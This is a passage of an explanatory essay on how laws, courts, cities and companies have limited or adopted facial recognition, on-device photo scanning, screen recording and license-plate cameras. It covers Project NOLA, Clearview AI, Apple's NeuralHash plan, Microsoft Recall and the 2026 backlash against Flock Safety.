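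After New Orleans barred its police from using facial recognition as a general surveillance tool, a nonprofit began scanning faces in the city. Project NOLA, run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, has access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars and other private property. In 2022 or early 2023, Lagarde began adding cameras that recognize faces, and the network now has about 200 of them. When one spotted someone on his watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to police officers' phones.

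The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that officers had received these alerts for two years. The cameras played a role in dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. None of these cases appeared in the department's required reports to the council. The city had no contract with Project NOLA and did not pay it.

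Officials disagreed about whether police had broken the law. District attorney Jason Williams compared Lagarde to a neighbor who looks out of her window and reports a crime. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local anti-crime group, argued in the group's *Face value* that the ordinance let police use results they had neither requested nor controlled, so "no law was broken."

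That argument doesn't fit everything the officers did, though it could apply to an unexpected phone call. In one case, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent Lagarde pictures of a suspect and asked for help finding him. Lagarde identified the man and added him to the watch list, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter. The police report did not mention facial recognition.

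The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the automatic alerts in April 2025, shortly before the story appeared. Police use of facial recognition evidently fell but did not end. Project NOLA, which wanted the pause lifted, said that police requests for video dropped by nearly 80 percent after May, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*. Stanley describes emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photos in November 2025 so that he could use facial recognition to find suspects. When a privacy researcher complained, the department replied that such requests were not a "use" of the technology.

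The council has neither approved the arrangement nor clearly forbidden it. A proposed ordinance did not advance. It would have authorized the live system, according to *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025). Kirkpatrick would prefer a city-run system with its own rules, because "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise." That idea also stalled. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that people feared state or federal agencies would take the system over, especially for immigration enforcement. Lagarde told Axios in September 2025 that his group still sent matches to state police and federal agencies.

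The ordinance thus shifted live scanning in New Orleans to Project NOLA, a supplier not bound by the rules for public bodies. The city's chief public defender pointed out that Project NOLA does not have to hand over information about its matches that could matter in court. The ordinance kept the police from owning the system, but it also left them with less responsibility for what it does.

### How many bans remain, and what did they change?

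In May 2024, the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted bans on police use of facial recognition in 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont. There seems to be no newer full count, but few repeals have been reported since, so roughly 20 local bans probably still stood in late 2026, including those in San Francisco, Boston and Portland. Since 2021, Vermont's ban has allowed police to use facial recognition when investigating sexual crimes against children. California's temporary ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023.

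Laws that ban only live scanning are more widespread. By the same group's count in May 2025, Maryland, Montana, Vermont, Virginia and at least 19 cities in nine other states barred their police from using it. Legislators who let police run searches after a crime have often still refused to let them scan crowds.

Courts have begun to limit what police may do with a facial recognition match. By May 2025, at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after false matches. *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (Crow's Nest, November 2026) reported that a judge had allowed a lawsuit to proceed against a detective who arrested an innocent man based only on a match. Such rulings leave the software in use but make it riskier for an officer to skip the rest of the investigation.

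No study seems to have measured how the bans affected crime or police use of facial recognition. The closest evidence is a study of adoption by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, published in the journal *Cities* in 2024, which covered 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020. They compared changes in cities whose police adopted facial recognition with changes over the same years in cities whose police had not, and found that adoption was associated with lower rates of serious violence.

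It doesn't follow that a ban raises crime, because departments that bought facial recognition may also have bought other equipment or hired detectives at about the same time. San Francisco's police weren't using the software when the city banned it, so the ban could hardly have removed an existing benefit. New Orleans is also a poor test. Violent crime there had fallen to historic lows by 2025, but the approved procedure had produced one arrest, and an unapproved network was also running.

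### The European Union's ban on live scanning

*The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) notes that European police had also used facial recognition for years before lawmakers restricted it. Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, has forbidden police to use live remote biometric identification in places open to the public. The term covers any system that identifies people at a distance by their bodies, so the ban includes gait recognition as well as facial recognition.

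The Act's ban on live facial recognition has three exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life. They may also use it to locate someone suspected of a listed serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

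Even then, a country must pass its own law allowing such use. Police must assess the effect on people's rights and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

Searches after the event remain legal. The Act treats them as high-risk, so police must meet extra requirements and usually get authorization. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, but it did not propose lifting the ban on live scanning.

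There is little public evidence of how well police comply with the EU's AI Act. Frankfurt's police began live scanning near the city's main railway station in July 2025, under a state law that requires a judge's order. They appear to be using the Act's exceptions as intended, so some cameras in the city now scan everyone who walks past.

Hungary put the AI Act to a more severe test in March 2025, when its parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who committed even petty offenses, which would include attending a march. Civil-liberties groups argued that this violated the Act, since petty offenses carry far less than the required four-year sentence. But the Act's ban applies only to live identification, and Hungary could argue that its experts compared still images afterward. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and police later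 said they would not penalize those who had attended. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers at least as much as the Act did.

### Britain after the Bridges judgment

Britain left the European Union before the AI Act was passed, and by then its courts had already ruled on police use of facial recognition. South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, in Cardiff in December 2017, and probably again at a protest the following March. He sued, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had acted unlawfully.

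The judges found that police policy gave individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watch list and where to use the cameras. They also found that the force had not adequately assessed the effect on people's data rights or taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But they rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was out of proportion to its benefits.

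Police could correct all three faults, so the ruling Bridges won in effect gave them instructions for using live scanning lawfully. They rewrote their policies and had the National Physical Laboratory test the software. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or sex at the threshold police were using, although at looser settings the software wrongly matched Black people more often.

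Use then grew in London, where the Metropolitan Police deployed live facial recognition a handful of times in 2020 and 203 times in the year to September 2025. In that year it scanned about 3.1 million faces, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. The software raised 2,077 alerts, of which the force counted 10 as false. That is about one false alert for every 315,000 faces, a far lower rate than critics had predicted. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people, though ten cases are too few to measure bias.

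In December 2025, more than five years after the judgment, the government began consulting on a dedicated law for police facial recognition. Until there is one, police rely on their general powers, data-protection and human-rights law, and official guidance. In January 2026, before the consultation had ended, ministers announced an increase from 10 to 50 facial recognition vans for forces in England and Wales. Crow's Nest reported that by November 2026 Merseyside Police were preparing to use live facial recognition in Liverpool with government money, and that London's police had given 100 officers facial recognition on their phones in a trial.

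London's police scan millions of faces a year, while San Francisco still forbids its detectives to use facial recognition to search for even one. Differences in law and politics can explain this, but differences in price or accuracy cannot, because both cities are rich and their police can afford the same software.

### China's limits on private use

China has perhaps the world's largest system of police cameras, but its government has also restricted facial recognition. Residents had complained for years about companies that demanded face scans. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had started requiring annual-pass holders to scan their faces to enter. A court ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him about 1,000 yuan.

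National rules took effect on June 1, 2025. A business must have a specific and necessary purpose for using facial recognition. If it relies on consent, it must ask for that consent separately. It may not make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. The rules forbid facial recognition equipment in hotel rooms, public toilets and changing rooms. Any organization that stores the facial data of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

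The same rules allow facial recognition cameras in public places where public security requires them, so the rules do little to limit the police. China's government restricted how companies may use a technology that it uses heavily itself. A resident can now ask to enter an apartment complex without a face scan, but has no comparable right to refuse the police camera on the street outside.

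## When large companies hold a technology back, do others release it?

Companies sometimes hold back a surveillance technology although no law requires it. A manager who wants to release it anyway can always argue that another company will if theirs doesn't. That argument justifies a release only if a rival would soon offer much the same product to about as many people.

### The face search that Google and Facebook withheld

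A face search engine uses a picture of a stranger to find other pictures of them online, often with their name. In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it" (Consumer Watchdog, *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*). He thought people could use it in very bad ways as well as very good ones. Newser's *Google* (2011) reports that he also expected "some company" to release such a tool.

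Google's tool was mediocre by later standards. According to the Star Tribune, Schmidt told a University of Minnesota audience that it had a 50 percent chance of identifying someone from a front-on picture if at least 13 photographs of that person were online.

Facebook released a limited version of its facial recognition, which suggested the names of users' friends in photographs, and kept a more general version private. *The technology Facebook and Google didn't dare release* describes a demonstration inside the company in 2017. An engineer wore a smartphone above his forehead, and two seconds after he turned toward a colleague, a robotic voice said the colleague's name. According to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*, Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Facebook's parent company, Meta, told staff in 2021 that wide access to such a tool was "a debate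 we need to have with the public."

### How Clearview built its own

By then a small New York company, Clearview AI, had been selling face search to police for about two years. The New York Times' *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* (2020) revealed how the company worked.

1. A program collected photographs of faces from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other websites, and saved a link to each source.
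2. A neural network turned each face into a list of numbers, called a vector.
3. Clearview grouped photographs with similar vectors into "neighborhoods".
4. When an officer uploaded a picture, the system calculated its vector and showed the photographs in the same neighborhood, with their links.

Clearview let police find people who weren't in government photo databases. In early 2019 the Indiana State Police tried it on a picture of a man who had shot someone in a park. He had no driver's license and no adult arrest record, but he appeared in a video on social media with his name in the caption. The police solved the case within 20 minutes.

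Clearview's founders were Hoan Ton-That, who had earlier made an app that put Donald Trump's hair on other people's heads, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to Mayor Rudolph Giuliani. They began in 2016 with a couple of engineers. Schwartz paid for the servers, and Ton-That lived partly on credit card debt. The company had raised only about $7 million by the time of the article.

They could do this so cheaply because larger companies had already done much of the work. Those companies held back the finished product, but its two main components, the research and the photos, were in public view. Clearview derived its algorithm from academic papers, and researchers at Facebook and Google had published major advances in facial recognition in 2014 and 2015. Social networks had persuaded billions of people to post pictures under their own names. The networks' rules forbade copying those pictures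 in bulk, but Clearview did so anyway.

Clearview also had much less to lose than Google. It had no ordinary users who might leave, and hardly anyone knew it existed. Kashmir Hill, the reporter who exposed it, told The Markup in *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"* (2023) that she had expected to find a technological mastermind but didn't. She called Clearview's breakthrough ethical, meaning that its founders were willing to do what others were not.

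The company sold the tool by giving officers free 30-day trials and letting them persuade their departments to pay for it, for as little as $2,000 a year. More than 600 law enforcement agencies started using it within a year. A client list that leaked soon afterward also included Walmart and the NBA, according to Fortune (2020). One investor, David Scalzo, told The New York Times that laws must determine what is legal, "but you can't ban technology."

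### What Illinois and Europe did to Clearview's market

Since 2008, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has banned companies from collecting people's fingerprints, iris scans or faceprints without notifying them and getting their written consent. People can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. They can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each deliberate or reckless one, so a company that scans a million faces without consent could owe $1 billion.

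The law evidently changes what companies do. Madison Square Garden's owner used facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it, including one taking her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show in New York. Hill points out that the company did not use the technology at its Chicago theater.

The ACLU and other groups sued Clearview under the Illinois law in May 2020 and settled two years later. According to the ACLU's *Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*, the settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. Clearview also had to stop offering trials to police officers without their employers' knowledge, and it cannot give anyone in Illinois, including the police, access to the database until 2027.

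The settlement let Clearview continue its main business, selling to federal agencies and to police outside Illinois. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clearview AI agrees to limit sales of its facial recognition database* notes that Clearview could also sell companies its algorithm without the photographs. Ton-That said he had no plans to offer the database to anyone but government agencies. Clearview had already closed private companies' accounts during the first wave of lawsuits, so the settlement mostly made that change permanent.

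A separate class action has gone less smoothly. Clearview could not afford a large payout, so it offered a 23 percent stake in the company to the people whose faces it had collected. They would have profited if Clearview grew. Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025) reported that a judge valued the stake at $51.75 million and approved the deal. On July 13, 2026, an appeals court threw out the approval. Writing for the court, Hamilton (2026) accepted the idea of paying people in equity and the lack of new limits on Clearview's conduct. *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026) explains that the court rejected the deal because the nationwide class and the smaller state groups had different interests but no separate representatives.

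European regulators treated Clearview more harshly but achieved less. France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it a combined total of nearly €100 million, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). That is about half the company's value in early 2024. The Dutch regulator alone fined it €30.5 million, issued four orders to stop, and noted that Clearview had knowingly carried on after the earlier penalties, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). But regulators have found no way to enforce their penalties against a company in New York. The Austrian privacy group noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint in October 2025, hoping to put Clearview's executives at risk of arrest if they travel to Europe.

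Demand for face search also persisted in Europe. After journalists used a similar tool to find a German terrorist who had been in hiding for decades, Germany's governing parties proposed in 2024 to let the federal police search public photographs in the same way.

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has fought its fine, which was £7.5 million. A tribunal ruled in October 2025 that UK data law applies to the company, even though it sells only to foreign police and governments. Clearview won permission to appeal that December. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that its technology does not monitor anyone's behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business. Such an order may be difficult for Clearview because a photograph doesn't show which country its subject lives in.

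In late 2026 Clearview is well established, though narrower than its founders intended. It says it has more than 60 billion images, twenty times as many as in early 2020. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $9.2 million contract with it in September 2025 for investigations of child sexual exploitation and assaults on officers, according to Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*. The US border agency signed a much smaller contract for "tactical targeting" in February 2026. Clearview is also testing a tool that starts from a face match and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

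### The police pauses of June 2020

After the murder of George Floyd, three of the largest American technology companies stepped back from police facial recognition within four days.

IBM went first. On June 8, 2020, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling. In 2023 IBM won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometric matching system for Britain's Home Office, with facial recognition for police and immigration officials. IBM said that this was not general-purpose software and that nobody would use it for mass surveillance. The contract doesn't break the promise as IBM worded it, but many people who applauded that promise in 2020 would not have expected the company to take the work.

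On June 10, 2020, Amazon promised to keep police from using Rekognition, its image-analysis service, for one year, and hoped that Congress would write rules in the meantime. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely. It does not appear to have lifted it since. The pause covers face comparison by police in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing people. It does not cover consumer products, and in December 2025 Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, began offering American customers a feature that recognizes familiar visitors by their faces. Ring left out Illinois, Texas and Portland, which restrict private companies' use of facial recognition.

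Microsoft said on June 11, 2020 that it did not sell facial recognition to American police departments and would not until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". There is still no such law. Microsoft later wrote the refusal into its terms of service, and in 2024 it also barred American police from using its hosted OpenAI models for facial recognition. Microsoft was vaguer about federal agencies, and emails obtained by the ACLU showed it had earlier tried to sell the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration.

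The police lost very little from these pauses. Amazon had only a few known police customers, the best known being a sheriff's office in Oregon, and Microsoft said it had none. The main suppliers were specialists such as NEC, Idemia, Cognitec, Rank One and DataWorks Plus, and they kept selling. Clearview publicly welcomed the chance to serve police when larger companies would not. Some departments had already chosen Clearview. Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* reports that the police at Nashville's airport have used it since May 2020, the month before the pauses.

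Most departments never had to change supplier, so this was not displacement on a large scale. The companies' refusal still kept police facial recognition out of the cloud services that millions of organizations already use, where a department could have switched it on without a separate purchase. Nobody has measured how much difference this made. The pauses were most useful as a signal to legislators, but Congress ignored it.

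### Facebook deletes a billion faceprints

On November 2, 2021, Facebook announced that it would shut down the system that recognized people in users' photos and delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned the feature on.

Facebook cited public concern and the lack of clear rules. It also had a financial reason, since it had just agreed to pay $650 million for violating the Illinois biometric law. In 2024 it paid Texas another $1.4 billion over the same feature. Facebook kept the underlying software and said facial recognition might still be useful for narrower purposes.

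Meta returned to facial recognition in October 2024. It began comparing faces in suspicious advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures, because fraudsters were using famous faces to sell fake investments. It also let people who had lost access to their accounts prove who they were with a video selfie. Meta says it deletes the facial data immediately after each comparison. This is a considerable redesign, because both uses check one face against a known person's pictures, whereas the old system searched a user's friends to identify someone.

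Meta's plans for smart glasses come much closer to the 2017 demonstration. In June 2026 *WIRED* found code for a feature called NameTag in the phone app for Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses. According to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), the feature could turn any face the camera captured into a biometric signature and match it against profiles on the phone, without notifying the person. More than 50 million phones had the app. Horne (2026) reports in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that Meta had not switched NameTag on, though its core components had been in the app since January.

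Meta called the work "purely exploratory" and removed the code a day after the article appeared. An earlier company memo, which reached the press in February 2026, had suggested releasing the feature when critics would be busy with other matters. So the removal looks like a delay, and Meta has not promised to abandon the feature.

Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a faceprint, so SmarterArticles goes too far in arguing that no law protects bystanders from such glasses. However, it is unclear how the Illinois law applies if the faceprint never leaves the wearer's phone.

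Others could already build face recognition glasses from existing products. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair of Meta's glasses to PimEyes, a face search website open to the public, and identified strangers they met, in some cases finding their home addresses. They chose not to release their software. Clearview had also designed a prototype for glasses by 2020 and said it had no plans to sell it.

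### Apple's plan to scan photographs

On August 5, 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Other companies already ran such checks on their own servers. Apple wanted to do part of the checking on the phone, so that it would learn nothing about anyone's innocent pictures.

1. The phone would calculate a NeuralHash for each photograph, a number designed to stay the same if someone resized or recolored the picture.
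2. It would compare this number with a scrambled list of numbers for known abuse images. The scrambling kept both the phone and its owner from learning whether there was a match.
3. The phone would record the result in an encrypted "voucher" and upload it with the photograph.
4. Apple would be able to open the matching vouchers only if an account had about 30 of them.
5. An employee would then look at reduced copies of those pictures and, if they did show abuse, report the account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

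The threshold gave strong protection against accidents. If the software wrongly matches one innocent photograph in a million, and errors are independent, someone with 100,000 photographs has nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one false match but almost no chance of 30. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

That calculation doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's own software and made two different pictures that produced the same number. Someone could in principle send a victim harmless-looking images designed to match. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that a second, secret check on its servers would catch such pictures.

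The most damaging objection was that governments could demand that Apple use the tool to search for other images. The phone could not detect what the pictures on the list showed, so a list of protest posters or banned cartoons would work equally well. Apple said it would refuse any such demand and would include only images listed by child-safety groups in at least two countries. More than 90 civil-society groups still asked it to drop the plan. They doubted that, once the tool existed, Apple could keep refusing a government that controlled access to a large market.

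There were also serious arguments for the plan. In 2020 Facebook made more than 20 million reports to the national center, while Apple made 265. People who share such images are very unlikely to have avoided Apple's products to that extent. Every copy in circulation prolongs the harm to the child it shows. A system that recognizes only known images is also less intrusive than a company searching every picture on its servers. In December 2024, victims sued Apple for abandoning the plan.

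Apple postponed the plan on September 3, 2021, four weeks after announcing it. It dropped the plan in December 2022 and on the same day announced optional encryption for iCloud photographs that Apple itself cannot unlock. In 2023 it adopted much of its critics' argument, saying that scanning private data would give thieves new opportunities and could lead to demands for much broader searches. Apple kept one part of the original announcement in a redesigned form. Children's phones can warn them about nude pictures in messages, but Apple removed a planned feature that would have told parents when a young child viewed one.

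### The EU takes up the idea

In May 2022, while Apple's plan was still officially on hold, the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to detect child abuse material. In an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company would have had to check messages on the phone before encrypting them. The proposal revived Apple's basic idea and extended it beyond stored photographs to private messages. It also covered unknown images and adults' attempts to groom children. Software can only estimate whether something falls into either category, which produces many more errors than matching images against a list of known ones.

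Opponents called the proposal "chat control". In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt encrypted services and to limit orders to people or groups under suspicion. National governments argued for another two years. After Germany refused to support compulsory scanning, they agreed in November 2025 on a version that left scanning voluntary, with a later review of whether to require it, and then began negotiating with Parliament. A government had tried to demand what Apple's critics feared, but no phone maker had the system ready at the time, and neither Parliament nor the national governments agreed to compulsory scanning of everyone's encrypted messages.

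### Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024 for a new class of Windows computers. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and makes the pictures searchable, so someone who remembers only that an email from last month had a blue chart in it can find the email. The pictures would also give a thief or an abusive partner a record of nearly everything the owner had done on the computer.

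Microsoft said, correctly, that Recall's pictures of the screen would stay on the user's machine, but that wasn't enough to protect the data. Before the planned release on June 18, 2024, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont showed that Recall kept the text it had read from the screen in an ordinary database, which other programs running on the user's account could copy. Another researcher published a tool that did so. Microsoft promised changes on June 7, postponed the release a week later and released Recall widely on April 25, 2025.

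| | Plan of May 2024 | Release of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On, unless the owner turned it off | Off, unless the owner turns it on |
| Opening the record | No further check after signing in | Check of the owner's face, fingerprint or PIN |
| Storage | Readable by programs on the owner's account | Encrypted, with keys tied to a security chip and data handled in a protected part of memory |
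| Passwords and card numbers | No filter | Filter on by default |
| Removal | Owner could switch it off | Owner can uninstall it |

Recall's filter still misses some sensitive text, and the tool can capture a video call without the other person's permission. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its windows on Windows 11. But users who never turn Recall on now have no record on their computers for anyone to steal, and most people leave default settings alone.

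### How much time did restraint buy?

Schmidt was right that some company would release face search. Clearview had a working tool by the end of 2017 and its first paying police customer in 2019, six to eight years after Google withheld its own. Google's decision doesn't account for the whole delay, because its tool missed about half of the people it should have found. If the technology became good enough around 2014, when Facebook published its results, the delay to a reliable tool was closer to three to five years.

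The prediction that someone else would release face search to the public has been right about its existence, but so far wrong about its wide use. PimEyes, which two Polish programmers developed, lets anyone search for a face, but no large company has built face search into a phone or search engine that billions of people use. Google and Meta still have not released one, fifteen years after Schmidt's announcement and nine years after the demonstration at Facebook. Allyn, in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*, reported that most observers thought a release was just a matter of time. They pointed to chatbots, which the large companies kept in their laboratories until OpenAI released ChatGPT. NameTag suggests that Meta may yet release face search.

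The 2020 pauses in selling facial recognition to police delayed almost nothing, because other companies were already selling the same technology. Microsoft held back Recall and released a safer version ten months later. A small company had been selling Rewind, a similar screen recorder for Macs, since 2022. But Rewind's users had chosen to install it, whereas Microsoft had planned to turn Recall on for everyone who bought one of the new Copilot+ PCs.

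Apple's scanner has had no successor in more than five years. Competitors had little reason to copy it, since they could already scan unencrypted pictures on their own servers. Only Apple could build a scanner into the iPhone's upload process, so its decision to hold the scanner back was final unless a government overruled it.

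## Why did American cities drop license-plate cameras, and what replaced them?

In 2025 and 2026, residents of American cities turned against license-plate readers that police were already using every day. That made the decision harder for cities than for Apple, which gave up its photo scanner before anyone had used it. By early September 2026, more than 200 cities and counties had dropped Flock Safety, the best-known supplier. They were a small share of its customers, and some of them bought similar cameras from a competitor.

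### How Flock connected local cameras

Plate readers are much older than Flock. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, dates them to the 1970s and cites an estimate that about 40 percent of American law enforcement agencies used them in some form by 2022. A modern system works in five steps.

1. A roadside camera photographs a passing vehicle and its plate, and records the place and time.
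2. Software turns the picture of the plate into text.
3. The system compares that text with police lists, such as the FBI's file of stolen vehicles and alerts for missing children.
4. If it finds a match, it notifies officers nearby.
5. It stores the record for later searches, whether or not there was a match.

Flock's main addition was a shared search. According to *Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (Gioino, 2026), Garrett Langley, an engineer, started the company in Atlanta in 2017 after a string of break-ins in his neighborhood. His first customers were homeowners' associations, but he promised a network that would pool camera data to help any police department solve its cases. A department that joins can open its cameras to other agencies and search theirs, so the network becomes more useful to its members as departments join and less useful as they leave.

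Flock says its customers own their data. The inspector general who audited the Los Angeles police found a contract that let Flock use certain material "for any purpose in Flock's sole discretion", and another that let it train software on anonymized footage. Even a city that fully owns its records may have given hundreds of other agencies access to them.

Petrovich (2026), in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*, reports that Pflugerville, Texas, learned through a public records request by a resident, Sam Aly, that hundreds of outside agencies had searched its camera data over several months. The city manager had staff cover the lenses before the council voted unanimously on August 25 to end the contract with Flock.

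Most of the 1.6 million searches were probably not aimed at drivers in Pflugerville. When an officer searches the whole network, the search appears in every participating city's log. If 1,000 agencies each made ten such searches a day, Pflugerville would log 1.6 million in 160 days. The residents' complaint is still fair, because officers elsewhere could look up their movements without asking anyone in Pflugerville.

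### Immigration searches, misuse and false alarms

In May 2025 reporters found that local police had made thousands of searches that appeared to concern immigration, some as favors to federal agents. That August, Flock Safety acknowledged running trials with two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security and paused them. Flock's *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) promised to help police departments "better understand how to control their sharing relationships", which seems to attribute the problem mainly to customers misunderstanding their settings. Some states restrict such sharing, and Gioino reports allegations that departments broke state law by sharing data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Langley says that cities can now block outside searches tied to immigration.

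Other searches alarmed people with no particular interest in immigration. In TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), the law professor Catherine Crump cites reports that a Texas sheriff's office searched the network for a woman who had had an abortion, and that federal agents used it to identify people at a gun show.

Some officers also used the cameras for private purposes. A grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted a police officer on 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock information, and Florida authorities arrested two officers. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) describes a computer technician at the University of Georgia's police department who made 85 unauthorized searches, some about a hit-and-run involving his wife. In Hall County, Georgia, the sheriff's office reviewed 758 searches and flagged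 85 for a closer look, but some of those were for homicide investigations and other proper work, so a flagged search is weak evidence of misuse. Unlike a detective's phone call to a friend in another department, the system records who searches for what, and those records helped bring these cases to light.

The cameras also led police to innocent people. Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, reports that the Los Angeles inspector general found police had investigated 161 car owners in two months whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. The system can misread a character, or match a correctly read plate to an outdated list that still includes a recovered car. We can't calculate an error rate without the number of correct alerts, but 161 cases in two months is a rate of nearly 1,000 a year in one city. Police who think they are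 stopping a car thief may approach with guns drawn.

The Los Angeles police announced in July 2026 that they would not renew their contract with Flock, mainly because of its terms on data. But they were still negotiating with the company in September, so Los Angeles had not yet given up the cameras. The city's Board of Police Commissioners voted to require public input and its own approval before any new contract for plate readers.

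### How many places left?

Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, keeps the most detailed count of cities and counties that have dropped Flock. According to TechSpot, it had recorded 214 since 2021, 165 of them in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Ninety dropped Flock in August alone, about four times as many as in July.

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and contracts that places chose not to renew, so some entries may prove temporary. The Detroit suburb of Lincoln Park covered its cameras with black plastic bags that autumn while its council considered what to do.

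Two other groups counted fewer. Curl (2026), in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, cites the ACLU's count of more than 55 localities in the year to July 2026. Watford (2026) cites a count of more than 50 between January and mid-August from DeFlock, a grassroots group that maps the cameras. Secure Justice's figures imply about 75 from January through July, so the three counts are reasonably close for the months before the August surge. All three groups are critics of the cameras, but council votes are public and can be checked.

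The 214 departures over more than five years were a small share of Flock's customers. Flock told TechSpot that more than 5,000 communities used its products, while Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network* gives a company figure of more than 6,000 municipalities and 120,000 cameras in 49 states. Bot Mutiny's *Flock Safety to Cut About 18% of Staff After Buyout Program* (2026), relaying a report in *The Guardian*, gives more than 4,800 law enforcement agencies and nearly 1,000 businesses. If the total was 5,000, about 4 percent left. San Diego and Fresno made their decisions after the 214 were counted, so the number has grown, but even twice as many would be less than 9 percent.

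The pace of departures in August was more dangerous for Flock. It lost 90 of its 5,000 customers that month, just under 2 percent, and at that rate it would have lost about a fifth of them in a year.

Flock replied that new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, but it did not publish the number of new customers. With Secure Justice's count of 165 departures, that ratio would mean about 1,650 new cities in eight months, a third of all the communities Flock claimed to serve. It seems more likely that Flock counts fewer departures, perhaps only contracts that ran to their end.

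Flock's later decisions suggest real damage. In October 2026 voluntary departures reduced its staff by 18 percent, and on December 2 it cut 391 of its remaining 1,409 jobs. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack 2026) connects the cuts to a series of controversies that had led some municipalities to cancel their contracts. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News attributes them to slower growth than expected and notes that Flock did not cite police misuse as a reason. Since the company was still growing by that account, its network may have been gaining cameras overall even as cities left it.

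### Opposition from both parties

On August 28, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, barred state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. *The Texas Tribune* was about to report that one agency had quietly spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on a network of them. Three days later, Florida's transportation department banned all brands of plate readers from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis, also a Republican, had said that a drive to a roadside store in St. Augustine was "none of the government's damn business".

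Abbott's order covers only state money and Florida's covers only state highways, so both appear to leave cities free to pay for cameras on their own streets. But the governors apparently influenced many officials whom their orders did not bind. Smalley reports that several Florida sheriffs ended their Flock contracts after DeSantis spoke, many of them giving up the cameras everywhere, not just on highways. El Paso and several smaller places in Texas also ended their contracts.

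Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) describes opponents from across the political spectrum. Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of Flock, and he and Bernie Sanders introduced separate bills to restrict license-plate cameras. The Democratic mayor of Atlanta, Flock's home city, ordered a 30-day review. Florida governor Ron DeSantis warned of a state that tracks everyone with AI, while Democrats in San Diego talked mostly about immigration raids.

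### San Diego switches off its cameras twice

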